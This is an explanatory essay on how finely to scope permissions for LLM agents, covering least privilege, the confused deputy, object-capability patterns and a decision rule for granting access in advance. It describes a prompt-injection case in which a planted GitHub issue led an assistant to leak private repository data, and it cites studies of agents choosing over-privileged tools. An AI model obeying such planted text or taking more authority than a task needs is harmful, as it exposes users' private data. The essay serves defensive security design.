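# How finely to grain permissions for agents whose plans cannot be predicted

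## What is a permission, and what makes one coarse or fine?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by operating other software, for example to search files, send messages or edit code. Whoever runs the agent must decide what it may do, and sets those limits with permissions. A permission allows one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the files in a single folder. Its grain is how narrowly it is drawn. Choosing the grain is an old problem in computer security, and agents make it harder because the model chooses its steps as it works toward a goal given in ordinary language, so nobody has a list of those steps when the permissions are granted.

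An agent works in a loop. A program around the model gives it the goal and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which names one tool and gives values for its arguments. Ordinary software runs the call, using a credential (such as an access token) that the user supplied beforehand, and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses the result to choose its next call, and the loop continues until the model judges that the goal is met. The sequence of operations it chooses is its plan. Many agents find and call tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

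*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses a coding assistant connected to GitHub to illustrate a scheme that penalizes agents for extra power. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in projects called repositories and discuss bugs in threads called issues. The user asks the assistant to summarize the open issues in one repository. The model calls a tool named list_issues with the repository's owner and name, reads the list it gets back, calls issue_read on the threads it needs in full, and writes the summary.

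Anyone can write an issue in a public repository. The model receives both the user's request and a stranger's bug report as text, and it may follow instructions in either. In prompt injection, an attacker plants such instructions in material an agent will read, to steer it away from its user's task. GitHub (2025) lists issues, comments and README files (a repository's introductory page) as places where they can hide. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the attack on this kind of assistant. The malicious issue, which Willison reproduces in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, complained that the project's author was not better known and asked the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. An agent that complied leaked data from the user's private repositories. The attack needed no bug in the server. *Attack via GitHub MCP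 server* (heise online) explains that the agent could see the private material because it worked on the user's account.

### Permission, grant and authority

Parkinson and colleagues describe a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as reading issues in repository A. A grant is the set of permissions that somebody gives an agent for a task or a period. An agent's authority is everything it can actually bring about, directly or through other programs, which can go well beyond the grant. For example, GitHub runs automated build scripts for a repository, and the instructions for those scripts are stored in the repository as text files called workflow files. An agent with permission to write these files can make GitHub's machines execute commands of its choosing. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* warns that workflow files can also expose a second token, whose powers may differ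 from those of the agent's own token. The agent's authority therefore includes whatever those commands and that second token can do, even though its permission only covers editing a text file.

The classic rule for sizing a grant is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

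Practice falls well short of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that users and programs in cloud services used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. People tolerate this excess because most of it is never used. Prompt injection makes it riskier, because text written by a stranger can lead an agent to use permissions it would otherwise leave unused.

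### Lists and keys

Least privilege fixes the size of a grant but leaves open how a system should check it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe two ways, with everyday counterparts. A shop clerk with a list of credit customers checks who is asking, and computers do the same with an access control list, which records who may use each object. A lock checks only that the key fits. Its counterpart in a computer is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives its holder the right to use it. (The word has nothing to do here with a model's skill.)

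An access control list grants access according to whose program makes the request. A program runs under the name of the user who starts it, so it may do whatever that user may do, whether or not the job requires it. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that the program can use the user's rights without having to hold or point to any particular one. Under capabilities, a program can reach only the objects for which somebody has passed it a key. Lists make it clearer who is accountable for an access, whereas a key works, as Saltzer and Schroeder observe, however its holder got it. Most real systems combine lists and capabilities.

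*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about what ambient authority can do. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operators had given it permission to write files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

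The compiler had broken no rule. It had authority from both the user and its operators, but no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy notes that barring debugging output from SYSX altogether would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, while barring only the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. At Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

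With capabilities, the compiler would hold one key to the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no key to the billing file could not pass one, and typing the file's name would have no effect. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

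The GitHub assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token carries its owner's powers, minus any limits the owner sets, and the older "classic" type reaches every repository the owner can access. The token resembles a key in that it is a secret string that works for anyone who has it, but each tool call designates a repository separately, by name. So when a planted issue directs the agent to a private repository, the agent uses the user's authority on a repository the stranger designated.

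Separate keys for each repository would block that if the agent had no key for the private one. But if the user's task required private code, the agent would hold that key too, and injected text could still cause the model to misuse it. Hardy's compiler at least had fixed code that sent statistics to one place and debugging output to another, whereas the model's output determines where data goes each time the agent acts.

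### Eight ways to narrow a permission

A permission can be narrow in at least eight respects, and the assistant gives an example of each.

| Dimension | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Service | every account the user has connected | GitHub alone |
| Operation | read and write everything | read issues |
| Resource | every repository the user can reach | one repository |
| Argument values | any file, in any version of the code | files in one folder, in one working copy |
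| Recipient | output may go anywhere | output may go only to the user |
| Duration | no expiry date | one hour |
| Number of uses | unlimited | a single edit |
| Combination | any mix of permissions | never private data, untrusted text and an outside channel together |

Most of these are decades older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four, a payroll file that shows only salaries under $15,000, and passwords with a usage count. Their example for recipients is a tax adviser who may see a client's income but may not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Controls that follow information after its release were rare and incomplete in 1975.

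The danger of combining permissions can't be seen by examining each one separately. Willison calls the dangerous mix the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a means of sending data out. Removing any one of them breaks the attack but also makes the agent less useful. For example, GitHub's server has a lockdown mode in which the tool for reading a public issue returns an error if the issue's author has no right to change the repository's code. This stops the tool from passing a stranger's planted text to the model, but it also blocks every genuine bug report from outsiders, and those may be most of what the user wanted summarised.

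A grant can be fine on one dimension and coarse on another. Users limit a classic GitHub token by choosing scopes, which GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines as named groups of permissions (OAuth is the common standard for letting a user authorize one application to act in another service). The repo:status scope covers only the status marks attached to code changes, not the code itself. That is about as narrow as an operation gets, but the scope applies to both public and private repositories.

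The newer "fine-grained" tokens that GitHub (2022) introduced also limit the resource, but a token with that label can still be coarse in other dimensions. The owner can restrict a token to reading issues in a single private repository, with no access to its code. But the owner can also create a token that never expires, and cannot limit write access to one folder. Whatever limits the owner chooses, the token can read every public repository on GitHub, which exposes its user to untrusted text.

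### One token, two tasks

Suppose the user gives the assistant a classic token with the `repo` scope. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that the assistant can then use in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can write. Summarising one repository's issues takes two tools, both read-only. In their worked example the user has 50 repositories, so the token covers roughly 2,000 pairings of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

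The user cannot narrow the classic token to the task. According to the tool list GitHub (2026) publishes for its server, list_issues and issue_read both require the full repo scope, which also grants write access to code. Since January the server has hidden any tool that a classic token's scopes do not cover (GitHub, 2026), but this filter does not help here because the repo scope covers the writing tools too. The server's read-only mode would remove the 16 writing tools but leave every private repository readable. A fine-grained token with read access to the one repository fits the task much more closely, and Parkinson and colleagues judge that it would have prevented the Invariant Labs attack.

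Next the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which means the automated process that assembles and tests the code no longer succeeds. A token that can only read issues is now too weak, because the assistant cannot use it to change files or, if the repository is private, to read the source code. To fix the build, the assistant needs permission to read the build log and the source code, to change files, and probably to propose the change to the project's maintainers.

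The broad grant, which was roughly a thousand times too wide for the first task, is too narrow for this one. The tool that fetches build logs belongs to a group that GitHub leaves out of the server's default set. If the fault is in a workflow file, the repo scope will generally not cover the edit, because GitHub has a separate scope for those files.

Fine-grained tokens don't yet work with GitHub's Checks API, the interface for the results of automated builds and tests. GitHub also caps each user at 50 of them, so somebody who made a new one for every task would have to keep deleting old ones. The user would still have to guess which permissions to give each token, because whether the repair needs a source file, a workflow file or a second repository depends on what the build log contains, and the assistant cannot read the log until somebody gives it access.

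## Why can no grant fixed in advance fit an open-ended task exactly?

Someone drawing up a grant for an ordinary program that repairs failing builds could read its source code and list every operation it might perform. An agent has no such code to read. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to this difference. In conventional systems, programmers fix in code which component may call which, whereas an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants permissions. The agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after it has looked at intermediate results.

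The problem also arises outside security. Zhou and Zhang connect it to work on software requirements by Harel and Marron, who argue that the behaviour people want from a system can be incomplete and hard to put into words until the system operates in its environment.

A complete plan wouldn't remove the difficulty either, because most goals can be reached by more than one plan, and different plans need different permissions.

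### One report, two plans

Zhou and Zhang's example is an assistant whose user wants a report based on a set of approved records. A reviewer must see the draft, and the assistant must then send the finished report to a particular recipient. Under a local plan, the assistant processes the approved records itself. Under a hosted plan, it retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Suppose that both plans would produce an accurate and complete report. Written out as permissions, they look roughly like this:

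| Permission | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | needed | needed |
| Run an analysis program locally | needed | |
| Read the broader dataset | | needed |
| Send data to the hosted service | | needed |
| Share the draft with the reviewer | needed | needed |
| Send the report to the recipient | needed | needed |

Each row calls for its own decision, since permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it anywhere.

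Suppose the user has to choose the grant before the assistant starts. Granting all six permissions would let either plan run, but would leave two unused if the assistant follows the local plan, or one if it follows the hosted one. Granting only the three permissions that the plans share would let the assistant read the records and send things to people, but not do the analysis. Granting the local plan's four permissions would fit that plan exactly, but would stop the work if the assistant tried the hosted one.

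The user could grant only those four permissions and so force the assistant to work locally, which is often sensible. But the user has then chosen the plan, and has to know beforehand that it will work. If the records turn out to be in a format that no local program can read, the grant is too narrow, even though the task hasn't changed.

A grant can also be worded as a purpose, such as "whatever the report requires". This fits every plan by definition, but ordinary software can't check it, so a person or a model has to judge each call. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, a system that checks whether a call contributes to the user's task. They treat this as a test of relevance, which doesn't itself give the agent any authority. For example, uploading the broader dataset is certainly relevant to the report, but the user may still not want anyone to do it.

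### The least privilege for what?

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, that a program should have only the privileges its job needs, is clear enough when there is one way to do the job, but ambiguous when there are two plans. One set of permissions is smaller than another, in the strict sense, only if the other contains it. Neither plan's set contains the other, because only the local plan includes permission to run a program and only the hosted plan includes an upload. Each set is minimal for its own plan, which fails if the user removes any one permission, but neither is the least for the task. Counting permissions would favour the local plan, which has four to the hosted plan's five, but would give reading one folder the same weight as sending a whole dataset to another company.

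"The least privilege for a task" can therefore mean the least that the agent's chosen plan needs, or the least that any adequate plan would need. Zhou and Zhang are mainly concerned with the gap between these. If a perfect optimizer works out exactly which permissions the hosted plan requires, it will include the broader dataset and the upload, because that plan needs both, even though the assistant could have written the report without either. A user who sees only the hosted plan will naturally mistake its requirements for those of the task.

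Security textbooks also give a stricter version of the principle, in which a program that needs an extra right for one action should give it up as soon as the action is complete. The minimum then depends on what the program does next. While the assistant is reading records, it doesn't need the right to send anything, and when it sends the report, it no longer needs access to the records. A grant that stays the same throughout has to cover every step, so it is too wide at nearly every moment, even when the plan is fully known and never changes.

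A fixed grant can also become outdated. Zhou and Zhang mention a message waiting in a queue while the recipient's contact details change or somebody withdraws the approval to send it. The assistant's plan hasn't changed, but the permission to send that message is now wrong.

### Choosing a plan by the permissions it needs

If the plan determines the permissions, an agent could take permissions into account when it chooses the plan. Zhou and Zhang state this as a condition. Let G be the permissions in the current grant and A(π) the permissions that a plan π needs. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent looks for one that satisfies

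A(π) ⊆ G

A plan qualifies if every permission it needs is already in the grant. If several plans qualify, the agent compares how much each would access and disclose, what it would cost to run and how much effort it would require from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific addition to the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the user to clarify the request. If the grant G consists of the local plan's four permissions, the local plan qualifies and the hosted plan does not.

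Existing systems introduce permissions at different stages. MiniScope selects permissions to cover a plan the agent has already proposed, without influencing the choice of plan. Prudentia supplies policies and data labels while the agent is still planning, so they can affect the plan it forms.

By default, models often choose tools with more authority than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, covering 544 scenarios and 11 agents, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. According to Parkinson and colleagues, most tool interfaces don't let the model compare how much authority alternative actions require. They propose showing the model a measure of the authority each one requires.

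In the worked example, reading code has a power of 1 and writing it a power of 3. A multiplier raises the price as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three properties, which closely resembles the lethal trifecta. If the session has a fraction φ of those properties, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ). An assistant that reads public issues has taken in untrusted text, which is one of the three properties, so the multiplier is 1.5 and permission to read the repository's code costs 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository would add a second property by opening a channel to the outside. The multiplier would rise to 3, and reading and writing together would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An assistant that sees both prices has a reason to read the code and diagnose the fault before it asks to change anything.

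Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to show how the scheme behaves, and they leave open whether models would respond to them. A model might ignore the prices, since it has no inherent reason to economise, or it might save units and leave the task unfinished.

Some plans would be hard to compare even if permissions were weighted more accurately. One plan may need access to a sensitive local file while another discloses less sensitive data to an outside company, and which is preferable depends on whose policy applies. Zhou and Zhang suggest that in such cases the useful result is a set of adequate plans with their tradeoffs stated. The agent also has to learn what each plan involves before comparing them, which may itself require permissions, as with the build log.

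### How much the user leaves open

Some requests leave an agent far less to find out than others. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests by hand into three classes in *AutoDojo*, a benchmark for defenses against prompt injection.

In a **fully specified** task, the user states the action and all its details. One example is asking a banking assistant to change the user's address in a request that includes the full new address. Read-only questions also count if the request itself determines the answer.

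In a **parameter-open** task, the user states the action but leaves at least one detail to outside material. "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" is a request for a payment, but the amount and the payee are in the file.

In an **action-open** task, the user doesn't state the action at all, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

How fine a grant someone can write in advance depends fairly directly on the class of task. For the change of address, the user could permit a single call with a single set of arguments, plus perhaps a lookup of the account. For the bill, the user can permit a payment but can't yet say to whom or how much. Permission to pay anyone any amount is far too broad, and someone would have to open the file before writing a permission to pay one named company. For the to-do list, the user can permit nothing definite except reading the list.

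A grant can sometimes leave a detail open and specify how to fill it in. In another of Zhou and Zhang's cases, the user permits the assistant to send a summary to a partner organisation's contact, and a trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, which fills in a detail without widening the grant. If a document that the assistant retrieves contains a request to copy in Bob as well, following it would widen the grant, and the document's author has no authority to do that. Some parameter-open tasks are therefore manageable if the user can name a trustworthy source for the missing detail. The bill is harder because the payee's name comes from the bill itself, which a fraudster could have written.

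The two GitHub tasks lie at opposite ends of this scale. Summarising the issues in one repository is nearly fully specified, since the operation and the repository are fixed and the assistant only has to decide which threads to read in full. "Fix the failing build" is close to action-open, because it describes an outcome and the action needed depends on what the log shows. Ma and colleagues argue that typical requests fall into the less specified classes, because people delegate details. They don't measure how common each class is in everyday use, but the argument is plausible, since a user who had to state every action and argument would have little use for an agent. If it is right, typical requests are also harder to secure, as attacks succeed most often on action-open tasks.

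A short request can lead an agent to request many actions. BeyondTrust, which sells access controls, recorded the activity of coding agents on some early customers' computers for four weeks. According to *BeyondTrust launches AI agent security with new research* (Lagonsin, 2026), the agents requested about 1.28 million shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten commands per prompt. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) notes that the agents didn't necessarily carry out all of them. Many agents could also reach well beyond the computer they ran on, since 85% of the users had set up at least one MCP server. Those users had 4.35 servers on average, and one had 36.

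These numbers come from a company with a product to sell, and they count steps, not permissions. Ten commands that read files in one folder need only one permission, while one command that installs a package may need several. Still, the numbers make it hard to believe that a user who types one sentence has the resulting commands in mind.

### Two errors and what they cost

A grant fixed in advance can be wrong in two ways. An over-grant gives the agent a permission the task doesn't need, and an under-grant withholds a permission the task does need. Avoiding every over-grant would mean permitting nothing until the agent asks. If each shell command in BeyondTrust's sample had needed its own approval, users would have faced nearly ten approval requests for every prompt.

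A small decision rule shows how the two errors trade off. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Take one permission, and let

- q be the chance that the task will need it
- c be the cost of interrupting somebody to ask for it later
- p be the chance that an attacker hijacks the agent during the task and tries to use it
- h be the harm if the attacker succeeds.

If the user withholds the permission, the expected cost is q·c, because an interruption follows only when the task turns out to need it. If the user grants it in advance, the risk that could have been avoided is (1 − q)·p·h, which is the chance that the permission was unnecessary times the expected harm from having it there. (When the task does need the permission, the agent ends up holding it either way, so that part of the risk appears on both sides and cancels.) The user should grant the permission in advance when

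q·c > (1 − q)·p·h

or, rearranged, when q is greater than p·h/(c + p·h).

If the chance of a hijacking is one in a thousand and misuse would do 100 times as much harm as an interruption, the threshold for q is about 0.09, so the user should grant anything the task has at least a one in ten chance of needing. If misuse would do 10,000 times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 0.91, and the user should grant only what the task is very likely to need.

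For the failing build, permission to read the log is an easy case. The assistant is nearly sure to need it, and misuse would usually do limited harm. Permission to edit workflow files is a harder case because whoever controls those files can run commands on GitHub's machines. Suppose one repair in five involves a workflow file and h is 10,000. Since 0.2 is well below 0.91, the user should withhold the permission, and one repair in five will then stop and wait for an answer. If h were only 100, the user should grant it, and the assistant would hold it unnecessarily in four repairs out of five. The rule picks the less serious error in each case, but some error remains unless q is exactly 0 or 1.

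Small uncertainties also add up. Suppose a task might need any of ten permissions, and a user has a 90% chance of guessing correctly whether the task will need each one. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting the whole grant right is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The rule's most important assumption is that somebody judges the later requests well. It treats a withheld permission as safe from an attacker, which is true only if the reviewer refuses when a hijacked agent asks for it. If the reviewer instead approves a fraction a of such requests, withholding prevents only 1 − a of the harm, and p·h in the threshold becomes (1 − a)·p·h. With h at 10,000, a reviewer who approves half of the malicious requests lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.83, and one who approves nine in ten lowers it to 0.5. If the reviewer approves everything, the threshold is zero, because the interruptions no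 longer protect anyone. This is a real worry because users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, although that figure doesn't separate malicious prompts from the rest.

The rule also assumes that an interruption is equally disruptive whenever it comes. An agent that works overnight may stop at midnight and lose eight hours, so c could be many times larger than when a user is at the screen. With c at 10 and h at 10,000, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.5. A permission that the agent receives halfway through a task can also be misused for only half as long, so the cancellation isn't quite exact and the rule slightly favours granting early.

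A more awkward assumption is that each permission has its own fixed h. The lethal trifecta is a counterexample, because the harm one permission can do depends on which others the agent holds. Someone who applies the rule to one permission at a time may approve each for good reasons and still assemble a dangerous grant.

Finally, the user has to estimate q, which is hardest for the tasks where the estimate matters most. Almost every q is close to 0 or 1 for a fully specified task, but for an action-open task the user may have no better basis for the estimate than what similar tasks have needed.

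### How much of what people grant goes unused?

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures on excess permissions, which are older than most of today's agents and measure different things. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks* report found that 1% of permissions in cloud services were used. A paper that Koishybayev and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2022 found that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A workflow with one surplus permission counts the same as one with dozens, so the second figure measures how common the excess is, not how large.

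Some unused permissions are justified. By the decision rule, a permission that an administrator needs once a year may be worth granting in advance if waiting for it would do serious harm, for example when a service fails at night. Microsoft also has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells software for managing permissions. Even so, it would take a great many rare emergencies to justify leaving 99% of permissions unused.

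Unpredictable plans can't explain much of the excess in the GitHub study. A workflow is a script whose steps are written down before it runs, so someone could have worked out the necessary permissions from the text. People evidently grant too much even when they could work out what is needed, perhaps because an extra permission usually causes no immediate trouble, whereas a missing one stops the build. Coding agents add to this existing excess because, as Trent points out, they inherit the permissions of the user who launches them. If that user's account resembles those in Microsoft's report, the agent starts with all the permissions the user has never used.

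## How do object-capability systems grant authority without knowing the plan?

A user who grants permissions in advance has to decide before anyone knows which files or accounts the work will involve. Object-capability systems postpone that decision. A program starts with almost no access, and each request it receives includes the access needed to carry it out.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the original model in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, restate it in modern programming-language terms. Everything in the system is an object, which combines code with a private set of references to other objects. One object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference, and the message can carry further references. These references are the system's capabilities. Habitat Chronicles (2017)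 reports Hardy's summary of the approach as "don't separate designation from authority", where to designate something is to indicate which thing one means.

Ordinary object-oriented languages come close to this but have loopholes. A C++ program can turn a number into a reference, and Java objects that hold no references to each other can still communicate through shared global variables. An object-capability language has to forbid both, partly through its compiler.

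### Four ways to obtain a reference

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the four ways one object can come to hold a reference to another. The examples here involve a text editor and use the notation of E, the object-capability language presented in the same work.

| Way | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | (no code) | The desktop already holds the user's documents when the system starts. |
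| Parenthood | `def notes := makeFile()` | The editor creates a file and at first holds the only reference to it. |
| Endowment | `def checker := makeChecker(dictionary)` | The editor creates a spelling checker that has the dictionary from birth. |
| Introduction | `checker.check(letter)` | The editor, which holds both the checker and a letter, passes the letter to the checker. |

These are the only four ways to get a reference, so the checker can't open the letter just because it knows the file's name. In Miller's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". Anyone can therefore trace references to find an upper bound on what a program could ever reach, without reading its code. If a single object links two otherwise separate groups of objects, the groups stay separate unless that object introduces them.

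These rules let programs grant authority as the work requires it, so nobody has to predict that a user will write a particular letter. The editor already has to pass the checker an argument identifying the document to check, and that same argument gives the checker access to it.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

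```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names as text. Since the user might type any name, `cp` needs the ability to open every file the user can open. With `cat`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) looks up both names, opens the files and passes them on already open, so `cat` needs access to only those two files. In practice, Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority, even though `cat` could work with far less than `cp`.

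An administrator could not achieve the same result by writing a longer list of permissions, however diligently. Miller and colleagues borrow an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that nobody has all the knowledge needed to coordinate everyone's plans centrally. To list the least authority for every part of a system, somebody would have to understand the duties of every part, which change from one request to the next. The object making a request has the details of that request, so it can select the necessary permissions better than a user who has to estimate, before the work begins, how likely each one is to be needed.

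The editor can only pass on a letter it already holds, though, and something must have given it that letter. The chain leads back to a program that held everything from the start. The rules keep that broad authority in one small program that people can examine closely, but they don't get rid of the authority.

### Passing on less than one has

A plain reference gives its holder full and permanent use of an object. To grant less authority, a programmer writes an intermediary in a few lines of code and hands out a reference to that instead. This is called attenuation. In the sketches below, `def` creates an object or a function, and `to` introduces a message that the object accepts.

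A **read-only facet** exposes some of an object's operations and hides the rest:

```
def readOnly(file) {
    def reader {
        to read() { return file.read() }
    }
    return reader
}
```

The holder of `reader` can send it `read()`. A `write()` message fails because `reader` has no such method, and the holder cannot reach the file inside the facet. Miller and Shapiro also build a one-way channel by giving one program a write-only facet of a variable and another program a read-only facet of it. The variable accepts only whole numbers, so neither program can use it to pass the other a reference.

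A **revocable forwarder** passes every message on until somebody switches it off:

```
def makeRevocable(target) {
    var live := true
    def forwarder {
        match [verb, args] {
            if (!live) { throw("revoked") }
            return E.call(target, verb, args)
        }
    }
    def offSwitch {
        to revoke() { live := false }
    }
    return [forwarder, offSwitch]
}
```

The `match` clause catches any message, so the forwarder works for any kind of target. Whoever creates the pair gives away `forwarder` and keeps `offSwitch`. David Redell described this pattern in 1974, yet later researchers still argued that capability systems could not revoke access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists this claim among three common misconceptions. Miller and Shapiro trace it to the difference between permission and authority. After a revocation, the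 recipient still has permission to send messages to the forwarder, so someone analyzing only permissions would see no change, even though the recipient has lost all authority over the target.

The simple forwarder fails if the target hands out other references. Suppose the target is a folder, and `folder.open("march")` returns a file. The forwarder passes that file straight back to the recipient, who can go on using it after the folder is gone. A **membrane** closes the gap by wrapping everything that crosses it, in both directions:

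```
def makeMembrane(target) {
    var live := true
    def wrap(x) {
        if (isPlainData(x)) { return x }
        def proxy {
            match [verb, args] {
                if (!live) { throw("revoked") }
                return wrap(E.call(x, verb, map(wrap, args)))
            }
        }
        return proxy
    }
    def offSwitch {
        to revoke() { live := false }
    }
    return [wrap(target), offSwitch]
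}
```

A membrane returns each file in its own wrapper and also wraps anything the recipient obtains through that file. One switch disables all the wrappers. The person who writes the membrane doesn't need to know which files the recipient will open, so a membrane is useful when nobody can predict the plan. Plain data, such as text and numbers, passes through unwrapped, because nobody can revoke what a program has already read.

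A **powerbox** lets a person make the introduction. It is a trusted file chooser that holds all of the user's files, while the application holds only the powerbox:

```
def makePowerbox(userFiles, screen) {
    def powerbox {
        to chooseFile() {
            def picked := screen.askUser(userFiles.list())
            return userFiles.open(picked)
        }
    }
    return powerbox
}
```

The application calls `chooseFile()`, the user clicks on a file, and the application receives that file already open, without receiving the list of files the user chose from. The patterns also combine. If the last line of the method were `return readOnly(userFiles.open(picked))`, the same click would grant only read access.

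### Permission by pointing

With a powerbox, the user answers no security questions. Yee (2004) makes this a general principle in *Aligning Security and Usability*. Under security by admonition, a program has broad access and the computer interrupts with a warning when something looks risky. The computer cannot determine what the user wants, so it often warns needlessly, and people learn to dismiss warnings without reading them. Under security by designation, a program starts with very little access and gains more through the same actions the user takes to tell it what to do. Email attachments already work this way, since attaching a file also lets the recipient read it, without a separate step to grant permission.

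To apply the principle, Yee suggests that a designer who is tempted to ask "Is this action acceptable?" should find the moment when the user specified the action and grant the authority then. For email, he proposes a "mail handle" that lets a program write to one address. The user would pick a name from a system-wide address book, and the program would receive the handle for that person. A worm could then no longer send itself to everyone the user knows.

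Working systems have done this in practice. CapDesk, a desktop written in E, gave each application access only to what the user selected by clicking or dragging. Polaris, from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, did something similar for unmodified Windows XP programs. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it into a folder belonging to a restricted account, started Excel under that account, and ran a separate process to copy the changes back. Excel never had permission to access the original file. It could alter the original only through the copying process, and that authority ended when the process stopped.

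About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard were using an early version of Polaris by 2006, and one executive worked with it for several days before the developers told him it was there. Several users opened files or web pages containing viruses, and the damage they reported stayed within the restricted account. According to Miller and colleagues, users routinely left macros (small programs embedded in documents) switched on. The developers ran this small pilot themselves, so it is better evidence that people could work with Polaris than that it could stop a determined attacker. The test version also didn't limit network access, so a virus could still have sent an open spreadsheet to a stranger.

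Polaris had trouble with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets, a problem directly relevant to agents. The user had selected one file, but the work needed several, and the user might not have known which.

Roesner and colleagues extended the idea from files to devices in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). In their design, an application leaves space on its screen for a button that the operating system draws and controls. Pressing such a camera button takes the picture and grants access to the camera, so the user never sees a separate permission prompt.

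### What does "my invoices" point at?

Suppose a user tells an agent to "sort out my invoices". This request doesn't designate a specific object, since the invoices may be in a folder, an inbox, an accounting program or all of these. It also doesn't specify the operation, since "sort out" could mean file, pay or dispute.

In the `cat` example, the shell uses the user's authority to work out which objects the user means before `cat` receives anything. An agent usually has to work this out for itself by searching, so, like `cp`, it needs to be able to look wherever an invoice might be. This makes it closer to a search tool than to a spreadsheet. Yee recognised that search tools and disk utilities don't fit his scheme, and proposed that users give them access to the whole disk by installing them in a special folder.

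He also discusses a gesture that could express either of two intentions. On the computers of the time, double-clicking opened a document but launched a program, so someone who only meant to view an email attachment could start a worm. He proposed giving people separate ways to ask for viewing and running. The equivalent for an agent would be an interface in which the user drags in a folder of invoices and chooses "file" or "pay". This would work well, but it turns an open-ended request into a nearly fully specified one, so the user has to do part of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

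A compromise is to separate finding documents from using them. A trusted search program could look through the user's mail and files, show the likely invoices and let the user tick the right ones. The agent would then receive only those documents. This is a powerbox in which a search first narrows the list the user chooses from. It suits tasks whose materials can be found at the outset, but it suits the failing build less well, because each file the assistant reads may lead to another.

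### A model that holds many references

A language model can't hold references directly, because it outputs text, and text can't contain an unforgeable reference. Instead, the program around the model can keep a table of the model's references and let the model choose among them by number, as Unix programs do with open files. If the model outputs a number that isn't in its table, nothing happens. The surrounding program should also hide any secret that works as a key. Between machines, E represents an object by an unguessable number, which Miller calls a Swiss number because knowing it is enough to gain access, as people imagine of a Swiss bank account. If a model could see such a number, planted text could induce it to put the number in an email.

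Even with the references safely in a table, the model still chooses which one to use and for what. Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways of judging what a program may do. Someone who understands the code, as with a read-only facet, can rely on its behaviour. Anyone else should assume that the program may use anything it can reach. A model that reads strangers' text calls for the second approach, because nobody can reliably predict what it will do afterwards. If it holds the invoices, the bank account and a way to send email, a security analysis should assume that information from the invoices may end up in an email.

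The usual reply is to hand out references one subtask at a time. Suppose a controlling program wants the total from one scanned bill, and `reader` is an agent it has created for that purpose:

```
def [bill, stop] := makeRevocable(readOnly(scannedBill))
def total := reader.findTotal(bill)
stop.revoke()
```

If the bill contains hidden instructions to transfer money, they have no effect on the bank account, because `reader` has no reference to it. The user didn't need to foresee this step either, because the controlling program created a grant for it when the step came up.

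*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that each agent in a chain pass on only the resources needed for the part of the task it delegates, down to particular rows of a table or a single function. For high-stakes work, it recommends granting access only when an agent needs it and only for as long as the immediate task lasts. It would also require some agents to get a third party's approval before passing permissions on, because an agent may be competent to do a job but a poor judge of whom to trust with it. The framework is a proposal, and no experiments yet show how well agents would choose which resources to pass on.

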